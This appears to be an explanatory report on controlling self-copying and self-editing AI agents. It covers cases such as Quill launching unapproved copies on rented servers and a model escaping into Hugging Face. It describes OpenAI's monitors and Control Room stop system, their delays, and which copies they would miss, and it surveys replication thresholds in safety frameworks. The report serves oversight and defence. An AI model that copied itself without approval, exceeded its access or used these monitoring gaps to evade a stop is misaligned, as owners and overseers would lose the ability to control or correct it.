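The evaluation is better evidence of Ouroboros's skill than of its safety. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult command-line tasks, it scored 86.74% after an audit, compared with 83.8% for the strongest named rival. But Razzhigaev and colleagues turned self-editing off for the benchmarks, so the scores don't show how rewriting itself affects an agent's safety.

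The evidence on safety comes from Hope, which did not resist shutdown in any recorded episode. Razzhigaev and colleagues report no test in which someone deliberately tried to defeat the safeguards, and they don't say how many times Hope was shut down. Even 20 shutdowns without resistance would still be consistent with a true resistance rate of up to about 14%.

In one incident, nearly all of Hope's unsaved work was deleted, and its existing rescue mechanism started before an operator reset the system. The rescue was useful here, but the same mechanism could undo a deliberate correction. Razzhigaev and colleagues conclude that an agent may develop its own ways of preserving itself only if the supervising software keeps the power to halt, replace or roll back the agent.

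### Controlling the moment of copying

Quill could start a copy without anyone's permission because it could already rent a server with Marlow's account. In Yang's design, only a service outside the agent can create a new agent. The owner sets a quota in advance, and each new agent stays in quarantine until the owner activates it. It receives its own identity, keys and memory, and inherits none of its parent's passwords, private conversations or permissions.

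An agent can also have two parents, if an owner combines parts of both. Its initial permissions then follow this rule:

child's permissions ⊆ parent A's ∩ parent B's ∩ those the owner approved

If one parent can read email and make payments, and the other can read email and edit a website, the child can at most read email. This keeps a lineage from accumulating powers that no single approved agent had.

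Ouroboros applies a related rule to the temporary helpers it starts for large jobs. Helpers work in separate folders and can't change the live agent. Before submitting a helper's edit for review, its parent checks where the edit came from and whether it touches a protected file. By default, the tree of helpers can be up to two levels deep. If every agent started three helpers, two levels would produce 12 helpers and five levels would produce 363, so raising the limit slightly may create many more agents than the owner expects.

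A spending cap limits a lineage only if each copy's allowance comes out of its parent's. Otherwise, as with the Oslo and Lima copies, each new copy raises the total the lineage can spend.

Short-lived credentials expire unless the owner's system renews them. If Marlow had issued one-hour keys, Quill-2 would have lost access within an hour unless the system had recognised and approved it, whether or not Marlow had noticed the copy. This works only if a copy can't pose as its parent when it asks for a new key. The fencing system described earlier addresses the problem of impersonation for hosts that share one record.

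A signed record lists a copy's parent, its version and who approved it. The owner signs it with a key that the agent doesn't hold, so a copy can't forge a record. But a copy can still operate without a record unless hosts and customers refuse agents that lack one, as the legal registries discussed earlier would require.

### Watching and stopping a running agent

Logs are useful only if a person or a program reads them. Hope processed 79.7 billion tokens in 161 days, or about 495 million a day, far more than a team of people could read. Operators therefore rely on automatic monitors and have to decide which agents to monitor.

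OpenAI made that decision badly before its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November the company was monitoring all internal uses that involved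 tools.

The stop itself takes much less time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), Control Room marks the job as ended. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses. The stop isn't immediate because this software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the service returns.

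Most of the delay therefore comes before the stop. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to assess it. An agent can copy its identity files in less than a second, so it could start many copies in that hour. If all the copies draw on the same job, one refusal stops them all. But Ouroboros's command only ends processes under one supervisor, so it wouldn't stop a copy on another server.

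Control Room covers OpenAI's research systems, so it wouldn't catch a copy that opened an ordinary customer account. OpenAI says it has separate ways to take its public services offline. Neither system would control a copy that ran stolen weights elsewhere.

Outside the developer's own systems, model providers and cloud hosts each see only part of an agent. Quill-3's host could see a paid server running a popular public program, and its model provider could see messages about furniture, neither of which was suspicious alone. The companies could detect more by comparing records, but this would also expose the business of many innocent customers.

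### Cleaning up afterwards

After an incident, an owner should usually cancel credentials first, because this can stop copies that nobody has found yet. The owner can then search for copies by comparing server bills, access keys and model requests with the record of approved copies, and investigate anything without a matching entry. This search would have found Quill-2, whose server appeared on Marlow's bill, but not Quill-3.

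Rollback should come last, since a surviving copy could restore the fault. It also has to cover memory, because restoring the identity file alone undid only part of the change in Tallam's experiment. Ouroboros can return to an earlier reviewed version of its code without a new review, which speeds up recovery. But Hope had built up 227 MB of memory files, more than 4,000 times the size of a typical set of OpenClaw identity files, and nobody could check that much by hand in an emergency. An owner therefore needs dated copies of the memory that match each approved version of the code, and has to accept losing whatever the agent has learned since.

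### Agents that no one watches

Almost none of these safeguards work on an agent that runs an open-weight model on a private or captured machine. No provider can refuse its requests, and it may have no credentials worth cancelling. Its operator can also remove any protection built into the harness. Ouroboros, for example, is free to download and modify, so its emergency stop protects only people who keep it.

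The Toronto worm was this kind of agent. Once such an agent is loose, only its potential victims can still defend against it, by fixing weaknesses, watching for unusual traffic and wiping infected machines. The model's developer has its best chance to prevent harm before it publishes the weights, because nobody can recall them afterwards. It can test whether the model can copy itself and keep its copies running, and decide in advance what result would make the model too dangerous to release.

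### Self-replication in the companies' safety frameworks

Leading developers have written such decisions into safety frameworks, in which they state what they will do if a model becomes dangerously capable. Self-replication was prominent in the early frameworks but is less so in later ones.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked replication as part of a risk category called "model autonomy". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split that category. Self-improvement is still a tracked risk, so OpenAI must have safeguards ready when a model crosses a threshold. "Autonomous replication and adaptation" became a research category, which commits OpenAI only to study the danger and develop tests. If the danger grows, the listed response is to make replication a tracked risk.

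OpenAI's reason was that it had not yet worked out well enough how replication would cause severe harm. It tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Experts disagreed about the change to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2025) reports that several praised a stronger emphasis on replication, perhaps because the new text gave it its own heading. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also welcomed the research categories. But the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, wrote that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is a doomed approach, especially for autonomous replication.

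OpenAI's reasoning was easier to defend in April 2025, when RepliBench found no credible threat from the leading models. The 2026 experiments showed that researchers can measure much of the ability to replicate, and that agents can complete the whole replication cycle against vulnerable machines. They haven't shown that replication alone could cause harm on the scale that OpenAI requires. Thezvi objects that by the time someone can show this, it may be too late to prevent the harm. That is a good argument for a threshold based on the ability to spread, since a lineage becomes harder to remove as it grows.

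The definition also covers only replication that causes severe harm without using an ability that OpenAI already tracks. A worm that spreads by breaking into computers would therefore come under cybersecurity. The cybersecurity rules are strict, so this isn't necessarily a gap. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first of its models to reach the "critical" cybersecurity level, which requires stronger safeguards. An agent that rented its servers and paid for them through fraud would be much less likely to trigger those rules.

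OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It sets a much lower threshold for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It also includes loss of control, where people can't reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The highest of its three tiers mentions a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity against active resistance, but no tier mentions replication. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

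Under its self-improvement threshold, OpenAI would halt development if a model could fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be new generations of models arriving in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post, objects that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the halt. That is right if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the 2024 pace would produce 35 months' worth of progress. But an earlier sign in the framework, an agent better than any human research scientist, could trigger the halt sooner. The post's complaint that no outside evaluator checked the self-improvement category for GPT-5.5 is harder to answer.

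Anthropic's change began before 2025. According to a comment on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company's 2023 policy included a test for "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", and finding such signs would have required stronger protection. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this test with a checkpoint for autonomous abilities, which prompted further testing but didn't automatically raise the level of protection. The post criticizes the new policy for mentioning replication only in parentheses. According to the post, the old policy aimed at containment, which includes keeping a model from copying itself out, whereas the new one dealt only with security against theft.

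The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None mentions self-replication, although the sabotage threshold could cover an agent that copied itself to commit sabotage.

The 2026 rewrite also separated what Anthropic promises to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This explains why Anthropic made fewer unconditional promises, but not why the list omits replication, since Anthropic could have recommended a replication threshold for the whole industry without promising to follow it alone.

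Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had the most specific threshold of the three. A model would meet it if it could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version dropped that threshold and focused on automated research and deceptive models. The September 2025 version added the danger that a model might interfere with people's ability to direct it or shut it down, but didn't restore a separate threshold for copying.

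Reports of a retreat are therefore broadly right, though the companies made their changes between October 2024 and April 2025. The three companies no longer commit to act solely because an AI system can replicate itself, but they can also reduce the danger through rules on cybersecurity, sabotage and research. OpenAI may change its position again, because in August 2026 it announced plans to revise its framework.

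### International red lines

International statements have treated replication without human approval as a line AI shouldn't cross. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This covered both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories included Nobel laureates and former heads of government, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding limits, such as one on unauthorised self-replication.

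These statements don't require proof that a copy would cause a disaster. A copy of BobClaw would be acceptable because Alice ordered it, while Quill-2 would not be, because nobody at Marlow ordered it. This fits the way organisations already control access to money and computers.

The Beijing wording is harder to apply because it concerns what a system can do. Any capable coding agent with a hosting account can rent a server and copy a small folder to it. Read literally, the rule would prohibit many ordinary agents unless something outside them prevented unauthorised copying. It would be more practical for governments to require those outside controls, such as a quota and keys that expire. Even this rule would miss people who run open-weight agents in secret.

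### The cost of asking permission

Strict controls are expensive and delay training, even at a large company. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of monitored work. In August 2026, it paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

For an ordinary owner, the main burden of human review is the time it takes. Hope made about 9.5 reviewed attempts a day to edit itself. If a person spent 15 minutes on each, the reviews would take nearly two and a half hours a day. Useful repairs would also have to wait. When people complained that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check, which reviewing models approved. If the check had waited a week for human approval, the duplicates would have continued for another week.

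People who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading. If an owner receives 100 requests a week and reads only 20, chosen at random, a single harmful request has an 80% chance of being approved unread. Yang proposes letting the agent make routine, reversible changes by itself and ask only when a decision has a large impact, depends on the owner's preferences or would expand the agent's authority. If this leaves 20 requests, the owner can read them all in the same time. The agent should ask before starting a copy, gaining a permission, switching models or editing the review process, because these actions are fairly rare and can weaken every later safeguard.

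Memory doesn't fit this division well, because each new entry looks routine by itself. It makes more sense to let the agent write notes freely and to test the whole agent at fixed intervals, giving it the same harmful requests each time and comparing its responses with those of the version the owner first approved. Asking the owner to approve every note would bring back the original problem.
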